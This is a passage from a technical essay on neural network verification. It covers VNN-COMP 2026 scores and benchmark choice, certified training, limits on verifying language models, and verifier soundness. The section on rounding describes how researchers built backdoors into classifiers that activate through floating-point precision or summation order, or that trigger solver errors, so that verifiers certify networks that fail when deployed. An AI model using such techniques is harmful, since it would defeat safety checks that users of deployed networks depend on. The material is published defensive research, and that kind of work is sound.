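For a real network, these multiplications involve large tables of numbers, which graphics processors (GPUs) handle well. The cases that branch and bound produces are also largely independent, so a GPU can compute bounds for many of them at once. α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier, combines these techniques. The β refers to including the conditions from each split, such as "this ReLU is off", in the bounds. In the spike network, such a condition just shortens the range of one number, but that is no longer the case with many inputs. The tool also adds inequalities that rule out false solutions. Leofante and colleagues had already suggested in 2018 that verifiers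 run on the same hardware that trains networks.

These tools still use general solvers. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN computes tight limits on every ReLU and then passes a mixed-integer problem to Gurobi, much as Tjeng and colleagues did. NeuralSAT also uses Gurobi for its linear programs.

Results on the ACAS Xu networks show some of the progress. VNN-COMP 2026 included 186 checks based on the original ten properties, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. Ladner and colleagues report that three verifiers, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, solved all 186. PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds on each of the first 45 checks in the published results. Faster computers must account for part of the improvement since 2017, but they also speed up general solvers.

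### Specialised verifiers as ready-made tools

One could still defend the 2018 claim by arguing that the choice between general and specialised tools no longer matters to the user. An engineer today can download α,β-CROWN, which was built for neural networks, and use it without building anything. On this view, a verifier works "out of the box" if it accepts a network and a property in standard formats and returns an answer.

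Leofante and colleagues asked for common standards and a shared library of test problems because most researchers were reporting results only on their own examples. Engineers can now save a network in the ONNX format and write the property to be verified in VNN-LIB, which Pulina and Tacchella helped develop. VNN-LIB gained a more expressive second version in 2026.

VNN-COMP tests whether verifiers can use these files without human help. Each team supplies one script that installs its tool and another that runs it on a given network and property. The organisers run every tool on rented cloud computers of equal cost, and each team chooses either a machine with a GPU or one with more CPUs. The regular track, the main part of the 2026 contest, had 3,373 problems in 24 sets called benchmarks. The problems included image classifiers, aircraft systems, power grids and database software.

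A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and nothing for answering "unknown" or running out of time. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer, so a tool that guesses must be right more than 15 times as often as it is wrong to gain points. The best tool on each benchmark scores 100 and the others score in proportion, so a benchmark with a thousand problems doesn't outweigh one with twelve. The highest possible total is 2,400.

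Thirteen tools took part. The table shows the top four and SuperSimple, which finished ninth.

| Tool | Score | Counterexamples found | Properties proved | Total solved | Share of all problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,182 | 1,982 | 3,164 | 94% |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,161 | 1,947 | 3,108 | 92% |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,093 | 1,586 | 2,679 | 79% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 998 | 1,639 | 2,637 | 78% |
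| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,007 | 544 | 1,551 | 46% |

These tools handle much larger networks than the software verifiers did. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in a benchmark that uses VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. But some of those properties allow changes to only a single pixel, so they are easier to prove than the network's size suggests.

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, wrote SuperSimple to find out how far basic methods go. It first searches for a counterexample with PGD, the gradient attack, and then tries to prove the property with linear bounds. If neither works, it returns "unknown", because it has no branch and bound. It ran without a GPU. Kaulen intended the result to indicate what people without expertise or large computers could achieve.

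SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN, but only 27% as many proofs. Testing methods were therefore enough for most of the false properties, and more elaborate methods mattered mainly for proving the true ones. SuperSimple's results also varied greatly between benchmarks. It solved 149 of 150 malware detection problems, 92 of 186 ACAS Xu checks, and 26 of 194 problems about networks used in computer systems. An engineer would have trouble knowing which of these cases a network resembles before verifying it.

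A tool also has to support every operation in the network. In the traffic-sign benchmark, the networks reduce many of their numbers to +1 or −1. Only three of the thirteen verifiers solved any of its problems, and they found only counterexamples, no proofs. Licences are another obstacle. Three of the top four tools use Gurobi, a commercial product, for at least some problems, and the fourth, PyRAT, is closed-source but free for academic research.

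### How much tuning the results depend on

The contest lets teams choose their tools' settings, and some teams adjust them for each benchmark. NNV's developers, whose tool finished fifth, say they tailored their approach to each benchmark. The α,β-CROWN team publishes its competition entry separately and asks people to use the main version for any other purpose, so an engineer who follows that advice may not get the performance in the table. Kaulen says he wrote SuperSimple partly because leading verifiers are difficult to configure.

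NeuralSAT's developers, by contrast, say that their tool needs no tuning and "works out of the box" on the wide range of problems in the contest. If so, its 78% solve rate is the best available estimate of what an engineer could expect from an advanced verifier with its default settings. But the contest did not test this claim, which it could have done by requiring each team to use one configuration throughout. Wrong answers also reduced NeuralSAT's score to zero on two benchmarks, including one where it solved 89% of the problems.

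Ladner and colleagues list reducing tuning as one of their goals for future contests. Until then, the gap between α,β-CROWN's 94% and NeuralSAT's 78% reflects both better methods and better preparation, and the results don't show how much each contributes.

### Who chooses the problems

The percentages also depend on who picked the problems. Anyone, including a competing team, can propose a benchmark and set its time limits. A benchmark then enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it, and teams have a reason to vote for problems their tools can handle. Six benchmarks that got less support went to a separate track, where only six tools scored any points.

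The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, one of them with outside collaborators. For three of the seven, the team removed problems that basic linear bounds could already solve. This makes the benchmarks more useful for comparing advanced tools, but it also guarantees a poor result for a tool like SuperSimple. On those three benchmarks, SuperSimple proved nothing and α,β-CROWN proved 389 properties, which accounts for just over a quarter of the total difference in proofs between the two tools.

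The choice of benchmarks doesn't explain why α,β-CROWN won. It scored the maximum of 100 on each of the 17 benchmarks that others proposed. On the seven that its own developers proposed, it scored slightly lower than Vibecheck, with 643.9 points against 646.1. Those seven did increase its lead over other rivals, though. It beat PyRAT by an average of 38 points per benchmark on them, compared with 16 on the rest.

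The 94% success rate therefore applies to problems that specialists considered worth attempting, and we can't use it to predict how often a verifier would succeed on networks that companies use. Some proposers also altered the networks to suit the tools. The α,β-CROWN team wanted to include vision transformers, a type of image classifier, but considered ordinary ones too difficult to verify, so it cut the number of layers and attention heads and replaced one kind of layer with another. α,β-CROWN still solved only 123 of the 200 problems.

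## Can a network be verified as it was trained?

On the second reading of "out of the box", even a specialised verifier counts if it accepts the network exactly as trained. The collision-avoidance networks meet this condition. Engineers trained them to imitate a large table of advisories, not to suit a verifier. In VNN-COMP 2026, the best tools proved 139 of the 186 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

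Image classifiers give worse results. In one benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, nine networks with seven layers of 250 ReLUs classify handwritten digits, house numbers or small colour photographs. Three come from ordinary training and six from methods meant to make networks more robust and easier to verify. The best tools found counterexamples to 127 of the 180 robustness properties, proved 25 and left 28 undecided. If each network has the same number of properties, the three ordinary ones account for 60, so at least 67 of the counterexamples come from networks trained to be more robust.

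A counterexample is a correct answer, so these results don't contradict the claim that verifiers can handle unchanged networks. But they leave an engineer without a guarantee, and a better verifier won't help, because the network doesn't have the property.

### The case for training networks to be provable

Dijkstra wanted a program and its proof to grow together. For neural networks, the best argument for this is that weights can hide a property the network really has. Take an input x between 0 and 1 and the network

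output = max(0, x) − x

The ReLU is always on, so linear bounds show at once that the output is exactly 0. Now replace the ReLU with an expression that also equals x:

output = 0.5 + max(0, x − 0.5) − max(0, 0.5 − x) − x

The output is still 0 for every x, but both ReLUs can now be on or off. The best upper limit from linear bounds rises to 0.25, because at x = 0.5 the relaxation allows the first ReLU to output 0.25 when its real value is 0. Ordinary training does not favor the first version, because it measures only outputs, which are identical in the two versions.

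ReluSplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, makes this kind of change to whole networks. The rewritten network computes the same function but has more undecided ReLUs. A contest benchmark of 120 problems mixes original and rewritten networks. The two leading tools solved all 120, but n2v, which finished eighth overall, proved only 9 of the 96 true properties.

Training can also make a false property true. Another benchmark contains networks called neural safety certificates. Proving a certificate's properties shows that a controlled system stays within safe limits. The benchmark includes two versions of each certificate, one from initial training and one after fine-tuning, and its designers' full toolkit includes training guided by a verifier. The best tools proved 6 of the 12 properties and refuted the other 6. This split would result if every fine-tuned certificate passed and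 every earlier one failed, but the published totals don't identify which ones passed.

This approach requires someone to choose the property before training, and a company that already has a trained network would have to change or replace it. The approach also makes image classifiers less accurate.

### Why ordinary training leads to loose bounds

A ReLU is linear over its input range only if that range lies entirely on one side of zero. Otherwise, the verifier has to use a relaxation, which widens the ranges in the next layer.

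Interval bounds show how quickly this can happen. If l and u are the lower and upper limits on a layer's inputs, W its weights and b its biases, the limits on the weighted sums are

lower = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

upper = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. If every input can vary by r in either direction, a sum can vary by r times the total size of its weights, regardless of their signs. With 250 incoming weights of size 0.1, the range grows 25 times wider in one layer. Seven such layers could widen it about 6 billion times. In the real network, positive and negative effects largely cancel out, which intervals ignore.

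*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* measured the effect of depth on networks that read handwritten digits. Its method replaced some of the linear bounds inside each network with intervals. The final bounds stayed the same on a two-layer network, but changed by up to 5.6 on a four-layer network and up to 792 on a six-layer network.

In 2019 Kai Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues tried to prevent undecided ReLUs during training. They added a penalty for each ReLU:

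−tanh(1 + l · u)

Here l and u are the lower and upper limits on the ReLU's input. If both have the same sign, the ReLU is always on or always off, their product is positive and the penalty is close to −1. If the signs differ, the product is negative and the penalty can rise towards 1. The team also pushed many weights to zero, which by itself made some previously intractable problems solvable. The penalty then made verification another 4 to 13 times faster.

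### Training against a bound

Certified training goes further by training the network directly for the guarantee. Ordinary training minimises the loss, a measure of error, on the training images. A robust network needs a low loss on the worst allowed version of each image, but finding that version exactly would mean solving a verification problem for every image at every training step. Certified training instead minimises an upper limit on the worst-case loss, which is much faster to compute.

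The simplest version uses interval bounds. For each wrong answer j, let mⱼ be a guaranteed lower limit on the correct answer's score minus the score of j. The interval-bound loss is

L_IBP = log(1 + Σ exp(−mⱼ))

with the sum taken over all the wrong answers. Suppose a traffic-sign reader scores a photograph 5 for "stop", 4 for "yield" and 1 for "speed limit". The ordinary loss uses the actual margins, 1 and 4, and comes to 0.33. If intervals show that each score could move by up to 1 in either direction, the guaranteed margins fall to −1 and 2, and the loss rises to 1.35. Training then adjusts the weights to raise the correct score or narrow the intervals.

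Because intervals overestimate the worst-case loss, training with them also reduces accuracy by making the network robust to combinations of errors that no input can cause. An attack can underestimate the worst-case loss because it may miss the worst input. If an attack on the photograph reduces the margins to 0.4 and 3.5, the loss is 0.53, so the true worst-case loss is between 0.53 and 1.35.

MTL-IBP, a more recent method, combines the two:

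L = (1 − w) · L_attack + w · L_IBP

With w = 0.1, the example gives 0.61. A small w usually improves accuracy but leaves the intervals too wide to prove much alone, so a complete verifier has to finish the verification after training.

### The price in accuracy

Konstantin Kaulen used MTL-IBP to train six classifiers for VNN-COMP 2026 and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs in ten categories, and TinyImageNet has 200 categories. CNN-7 is a seven-layer convolutional network, and the wide version has more units in each layer. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proved that no allowed change alters the answer.

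| Images and largest change to any pixel | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
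| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Ordinarily trained networks have exceeded 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for about a decade. CNN-7 trained for certification misclassifies about 15% of unaltered photographs at the smaller limit and over 40% at the larger one, although even 8/255 is only about 3% of the brightness scale. Some of this gap is due to network size, since the best ordinary classifiers are much larger than CNN-7. In return, certified training provides guarantees that ordinary training doesn't. An ordinary classifier's certified accuracy at 8/255 would be close to zero, because gradient attacks at that limit defeat it on nearly every CIFAR-10 image.

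The first two rows show which network is easier to verify, but not which is more robust. The wide network classifies more unaltered images correctly, but the verifier certified almost six percentage points fewer images for it and timed out more than twice as often. If the property held in every case that timed out, robust accuracy would be 74.61% for the wide network and 72.62% for the narrow one.

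Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks timed out, using about 35 days of computing time in total. Kaulen argues that complete verification is becoming a major bottleneck for certified training, since better networks are of limited use if their guarantees can't be established in a reasonable time. For the contest he chose 60 of the checks, more than half of which had taken over 100 seconds or timed out. The winning tool solved 38 of them, given about six minutes for each.

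Even networks trained for verification can be hard to verify. Giving more weight to the interval loss can make proofs easier, but it usually reduces accuracy.

### Size and architecture

The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty in practice too, as α,β-CROWN's results on six of the contest's benchmarks show.

| Networks | Weights | Inputs | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
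| Generators of road images | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Drone stability | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |

VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many weights as the vision transformers, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change. Changing one pixel affects only a small patch of the early layers, so nearly all the ReLUs there are fixed as either on or off. The vision transformer problems allow every pixel to change by up to 1/255. Verifiers also had more time for VGG-16, an average of 20 minutes per problem compared with 100 seconds for the vision transformers. The vision transformer and CIFAR-100 benchmarks are among those that leave out the easiest problems.

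Similarly, in a benchmark on indoor robots, α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 problems, on networks with up to 7.4 million weights, but the camera movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Most tools failed on the drone benchmark, which has only 275 weights but whose properties cover whole regions of the drone's possible states rather than the surroundings of a single input. PyRAT, which came third overall, proved 15 of the 18 VGG-16 properties but none of the 68 true properties in the drone benchmark.

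Memory use doesn't follow the number of weights either. During branch and bound, α,β-CROWN stores adjustable slopes for each neuron in each case it is processing. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* reports that a digit classifier with 1.5 megabytes of weights needed about 1.5 gigabytes for these slopes. The paper uses two methods from the training of large language models to divide the work between graphics processors. It tests local robustness on digit classifiers, CIFAR-100 classifiers and one of the contest's small vision transformers, but not on language models. Dividing the weights saved little memory during branch and bound, because the slopes took up most of the memory.

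Attention makes transformers even harder to verify. In a ReLU network, fixing which ReLUs are active leaves a linear formula, so a verifier can split the problem into a finite list of linear cases. An attention head multiplies numbers that all depend on the input, so its output is still nonlinear after every ReLU is fixed, and the verifier has to approximate these products.

One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, including 77 that α,β-CROWN couldn't solve, though it finished tenth overall. The result deserves caution because the benchmark's designers had already removed most problems with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. A tool that answered "proved" every time could also score 200. ACT also received penalties for ten answers on other benchmarks.

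### Language models

Casadio, whose team created the contest's text benchmark, notes that computer vision was the first field to formally verify safety-critical networks. Most verification of text has concerned small networks attached to a language model, not the language model itself. The benchmark's two tasks are to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot and to recognise medical queries that call for care. A language model called Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into numbers, and a classifier with 128 ReLUs and about 4,000 weights labels the result.

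For each sentence, the team generated variants with typos, changed words and paraphrases, and drew the smallest box containing all their numerical versions. Each property requires the classifier to label every point in the box correctly. The two leading tools settled all 1,080 problems, and 662 of the properties were false, even though the team had trained the classifiers against attacks inside such boxes. As with the boxes around GPT-2's paraphrases, a counterexample may match no real sentence, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box.

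Two papers on small text models suggest that architecture matters as much here as for images. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) studies a toy classifier that updates an internal state after each word. The share of inputs the method could certify fell to zero once the matrix that carries the state forward could enlarge an error at each step. The smallest change the paper considers, 0.0001 to each number that represents a word, is well below the average effect of dropping a letter, and synonym swaps start at about 0.001. The comparison is somewhat harsh because the certificate allows every word to change at once, while a typo alters only one.

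*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) altered a single word at various distances from the end of a document and measured how large a change the verifier could certify. With interval bounds, the certified change collapsed as the distance grew in two older designs, GRU and LSTM, but not in Mamba, a newer design, or in a related model. The paper defined a collapse as a fall by a factor of at least 1,000 between the last word and one 128 words back.

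The paper also tests zonotopes, which are more precise than intervals. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) defines a zonotope as a centre point plus a list of directions, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. Quantities that depend on the same input share a number. If x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, zonotopes therefore correctly simplify the sum of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ to 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2, while intervals would give −4 to 4. But zonotopes took 19 to 35 times as much computation as intervals. At a distance of 1,024 words, they kept a tenth of the original certified change on 24% of the LSTM documents and none of the GRU documents.

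These results support training or designing text models for verification, but the same constraints might make them worse at language. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that limiting how quickly a transformer's output can change with its input stops its attention from focusing sharply on the words that matter, and that the resulting guarantees are too weak to justify the loss.

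One proposal is to approximate the transformer with a weighted automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns the text a number, such as a probability. The theory covers a transformer with a single attention layer and no feed-forward layers. A separate statistical test uses samples of a model's output to check whether the model's distribution of texts is close to that of a known automaton. This guarantee is about probabilities and doesn't show that any particular response is safe.

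The method needs a table with a row and a column for every text up to a chosen length. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, even a limit of two tokens requires about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this growth kept them from trying the method on real transformers. The test's stated guarantee is also too strong. Under it, the test should, with high probability, accept every distance below a chosen tolerance and reject every distance above it, but no fixed number of samples can reliably separate two distances that lie just either side of the tolerance.

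The checks closest to verifying a working language model cover either parts of the model or very small changes to its input. Zhang and colleagues certified GPT-2's next word on some inputs, but only against changes much smaller than replacing a word. Ladner and Althoff verified the accuracy of networks that imitate single layers, including layers of Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion weights. They state that verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model.

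Ladner and Althoff plan to verify the model one block of layers at a time. For each block, a verifier would take a box of possible inputs and compute a box that contains every output. If each output box fits inside the next block's input box, the proofs combine into one for the whole model. So far the boxes don't fit. At GPT-2's sixth layer, the input box is about five times too small, and enlarging it makes the later blocks harder to verify. One of the remedies they suggest is retraining the blocks to produce tighter bounds.

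The largest open models have more than a trillion weights, thousands of times as many as GPT-2. The number of possible inputs is an even greater obstacle. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens, and current models accept prompts thousands of times longer, which a user can fill with anything.

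## Does a proof hold for the network that runs?

Testing runs the real program, while a proof covers only a mathematical description of it. That description usually treats every number as exact, but computers round almost every number they calculate, so most verifiers prove properties of a network that differs from the one that runs. Verifiers are also large programs that can have bugs.

### How rounding changes a sum

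Computers usually store numbers in floating point, a binary form of scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. The 64-bit format keeps 53 binary digits, which is enough to represent every whole number up to 2⁵³, or about nine quadrillion. Just above that, it can represent only even numbers. If a computer adds 1 to 2⁵³, it has to round the result, and it gets 2⁵³ again. The order of addition then affects the answer:

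(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0

(2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1

The 32-bit format keeps only 24 binary digits, so the same thing happens at 2²⁴, or about 17 million. A computer that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gets 0 in the 32-bit format and 1 in the 64-bit format.

Every neuron adds up many products. The order of addition depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs the computer handles at once. A graphics processor splits a long sum into parts and may combine them in a different order each time. The same network can therefore give slightly different outputs for the same input. The difference is usually far too small to matter, but it can change the answer if the input is very close to the boundary between two classes, or if someone has chosen the weights to magnify the difference.

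### Networks that exploit rounding

In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard searched for inputs so close to the limit of a trained network's robustness that rounding decided the outcome. They found images that a complete verifier certified as robust even though the running network misclassified slightly altered copies of them. They also built networks for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity point out that this attack works only if the verifier and the running network use different precision.

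Mixed-integer solvers also calculate in floating point, and in 2021 Dániel Zombori and colleagues designed a small network that caused numerical errors in the verifier's solver. They could insert it into any other network as a backdoor, a hidden part that changes the network's answers under conditions the attacker chooses. The verifier then missed the backdoor.

Verifiers that use linear bounds can avoid this problem by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. Szász and colleagues call such a verifier theoretically sound, because its limits always contain the exact output of the ideal network. It is practically sound only if its limits also contain every output the deployed network can produce, whatever precision and order of addition it uses.

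The sum of 1, 1 and 2⁵³ shows how the two standards differ. A verifier that adds the ones first gets 2⁵³ + 2 without rounding, so that is both its lower and its upper limit. A computer that starts with 2⁵³ and adds the ones separately rounds away each 1 and gets 2⁵³, which is outside those limits. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier would not fix this, because the exact answer is also 2⁵³ + 2.

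Szász and colleagues used sums like this as switches. In each of their networks, one neuron adds a fixed list of constants. The result depends only on how the computer does the addition, and certain results activate a backdoor. They put these switches into a classifier of handwritten digits, which was 98.11% accurate with the backdoor inactive and 0.11% accurate with it active.

One backdoor responds to precision. The other three, Order1, Order2 and Order3, respond to the order of addition. The team ran these three in eight environments that differed in software library, processor and batch size. They then tested the networks with eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, for ten set-ups in total. A practically sound verifier would not have certified any of the 100 test images.

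| Backdoor | What activates it | Environments where it was active | Set-ups that missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | A chosen format, 32-bit or 64-bit | All runs in that format | 10 of 10 |
| Order1 | Many of the possible orders | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order2 | Adding one very large number in the first half of the sum | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order3 | Adding one very large number first or second | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

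The set-ups that missed Order2 include β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, two of the methods α,β-CROWN is built on. Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes on Order2 to luck, because those verifiers happened to use wider limits or a different order. The 2021 backdoor misled three of the eight set-ups that produced a result for it. One was MIPVerify, which Tjeng and colleagues had used to measure how many failures PGD misses.

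These results are a problem for testing too. With one library on a graphics processor, Order1 scored 98.11% when it received ten images at a time and 0.11% when it received one. A tester who used batches of ten would have approved a network that fails almost completely when users send single images. Testing is better than proof here only if the tester reproduces every detail of the deployment that affects the arithmetic.

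Szász and colleagues do not offer a practically sound verifier. If the deployment always adds numbers in the same known order, a verifier can use the same order, precision and rounding, and its interval bounds will be practically sound. If the order varies, the verifier has to find the order that gives the most extreme result, a problem they suspect is NP-hard.

### Rounding without an attacker

Most of these attacks depend on someone choosing the weights. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) measures how often rounding invalidates a certificate when the weights were not chosen for that purpose. The certifier computes in exact fractions, and its developers had formally verified it, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network.

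Murray tested three image classifiers and found false certificates for all of them, stopping after 30 for each. But these certificates involved changes to the image with a total size between 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, at least 70,000 times smaller than the changes the classifiers are normally certified against. At the normal sizes, a PGD search among ordinary digital images found no false certificates.

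Murray then acted as an attacker and modified the digit classifier, adding 1,000,000 to each neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the addition and subtraction almost cancel, so the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. In floating point, the rounding errors grow with the large numbers and remain after the subtraction. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but PGD found false certificates for 24 images at the normal size of change. The same modification produced 204 false certificates for a classifier of clothing and 370 (7.9% of those issued) for one of colour photographs.

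Rounding is therefore a minor concern for someone who trained the network themselves. A proof about exact arithmetic is much weaker evidence for someone who downloaded the network from a stranger, because the certifier cannot distinguish the modified network from the original.

### Errors in the verifiers themselves

A bug in a verifier can cause false proofs even when rounding plays no part. A false counterexample is easy to expose by running the network on it, but a false proof can go unnoticed unless someone finds a real counterexample. Some researchers therefore write test problems with known answers. Manino and colleagues wrote 912 such programs for software verifiers.

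The SAT ReLU benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 serves this purpose. It contains 100 random 3-SAT logic puzzles, half of which have a solution that makes the network's property false. Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains 60 properties, some with counterexamples that its designers hid from attacks such as PGD. SuperSimple, which searches with PGD, found none of these counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN found 45.

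The contest report by Ladner and colleagues lists eight tools with incorrect results. The count may combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples.

| Tool | Incorrect results | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | All 17 benchmarks it entered |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | Text classifiers (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | Text classifiers (54), three others (4) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
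| ACT | 10 | Altered digits (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | Generators of road images |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Agate's total is weak evidence about its proofs. The contest credited it with 254 proofs and no counterexamples. Its developer, David Shriver, reports that a last-minute bug in the code for processing counterexamples made the counterexamples invalid, and that he has since fixed it.

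NeuralSAT's 86 incorrect results on text classifiers are harder to interpret because the published totals do not separate two kinds of mistake. NeuralSAT proved 390 of the 418 true properties, so at most 28 of the incorrect results were on true properties and at least 58 were on false ones. On each false property it got wrong, it either reached the right verdict but gave an invalid counterexample, or claimed to have proved the property, which is much more serious.

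The table probably also leaves out some false proofs. When tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample, so a false proof goes unpenalised if no tool finds a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues say that future contests may use known answers where they exist.

SobolBox shows how much this method can miss. It samples a network's inputs, searches for the highest and lowest outputs, and reports a proof if neither violates the property. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound", because the search may not find the true extremes. The contest still credited SobolBox with 204 proofs and penalised it only twice.

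### Checking a counterexample

Rounding can make even a counterexample hard to judge. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that missed a constraint by no more than a small fixed tolerance. In exact arithmetic, the highest output of Bollig's network is 10.853, at (10, 0), so the output never exceeds 10.85305. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the organisers would have accepted both a proof of this true property and (10, 0) as a counterexample to it.

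The 2026 contest removed the tolerance from the input constraints. The organisers ran the network on each submitted input, using one fixed version of standard software, and ignored the tool's reported output. If the result violated the property without any tolerance, the counterexample was valid and counted against any tool that had claimed a proof. If the result came within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool earned full points, but its counterexample did not count against other tools' claims of proof.

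This makes the scoring consistent, but the reference run also rounds its numbers. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a borderline counterexample could still be valid on one computer and invalid on another.

### A verifier written by AI

Vibecheck came second in the contest and does not appear in the table of incorrect results. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software that an AI writes under a person's direction, often without the person reading the code closely. Vibecheck combines established methods, such as zonotopes, adjustable linear bounds and mixed-integer programming, with a branch-and-bound solver that they think may be new. Wehbe and Bak were also on the team that entered the older tool nnenum, which came eleventh.

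The organisers checked Vibecheck's 1,161 counterexamples by running the networks, so readers can trust them without reading its code. The organisers had no such check for its 1,947 proofs. The best evidence for the proofs is that α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 1,182 properties, and Vibecheck never lost points for claiming to have proved one of them. If those properties were a random sample of the false properties that Vibecheck will encounter, the 3/n rule would limit the share of false properties it claims to prove to about 0.25%.

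The contest problems are not a random sample, however. The teams proposed and discussed the benchmarks before submitting their tools, so developers could test on them and fix any errors they found. No benchmark was designed to exploit rounding, either. Vibecheck's record is good evidence that it works on problems like those in the contest, but much weaker evidence that it works on a network built to make it return a wrong result.

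The same is true of α,β-CROWN and the other tools, whose code few of their users have read. Reading the code might not help much. The developers of NeuralSAT and nnenum presumably know their code well, since they began work on it before AI agents could write a whole verifier, but both tools produced dozens of incorrect results.

### Proofs that a simpler program can check

If a verifier writes down its proof, users can check the proof instead of trusting the verifier. In 2022 Omri Isac and colleagues added this ability to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Their method relies on Farkas' lemma. If a list of linear inequalities has no solution, one can multiply them by non-negative numbers and add them so that the unknowns cancel, leaving a false statement such as 0 > 0. Users can check these multipliers with simple arithmetic, even when finding them took a long search.

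In a short example, a verifier proves that the spike network's output never exceeds 1 by assuming that it does and deriving a contradiction in every case. Six cases cover all eight combinations of on and off, and every multiplier is 1.

| ReLUs | Inequalities | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| All off | 0 − 1 > 0 | −1 > 0 |
| First on, others off | 1000x − 301 > 0 and 301 − 1000x ≥ 0 | 0 > 0 |
| First and second on, third off | 301 − 1000x > 0 and 1000x − 301 > 0 | 0 > 0 |
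| All on | 0 − 1 > 0 | −1 > 0 |
| Second on, first off | 1000x − 301 > 0 and 300 − 1000x ≥ 0 | −1 > 0 |
| Third on, second off | 1000x − 302 > 0 and 301 − 1000x ≥ 0 | −1 > 0 |

A checker only has to confirm that no combination is missing and that each sum is correct. Isac and colleagues tested their method on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, where it produced a checkable proof in almost every case and added little to the running time. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, a later paper by NeuralSAT developers Hai Duong, ThanhVu Nguyen and Matthew Dwyer, addresses the same problem. VNN-COMP does not yet require such proofs, but Ladner and colleagues call requiring them a long-term goal. The requirement would let the organisers reject a false proof without waiting for another tool to find a counterexample.

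Users still have to trust the checker. Marabou's original checker is written in C++ and could have bugs or rounding errors. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version, built in the automated reasoning system Imandra, that comes with a proof that it is correct. Even with a perfect checker, someone must still translate the network and the property correctly into inequalities. Those inequalities also describe exact arithmetic, so the proof does not cover rounding in the deployed network.

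### Proving that the verifier is correct

A checkable proof covers a single answer. Developers can also try to prove, once, that a verifier's method never gives a false proof. They usually do this by hand, which takes considerable expertise. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) presents ProveSound, a tool that automates this work.

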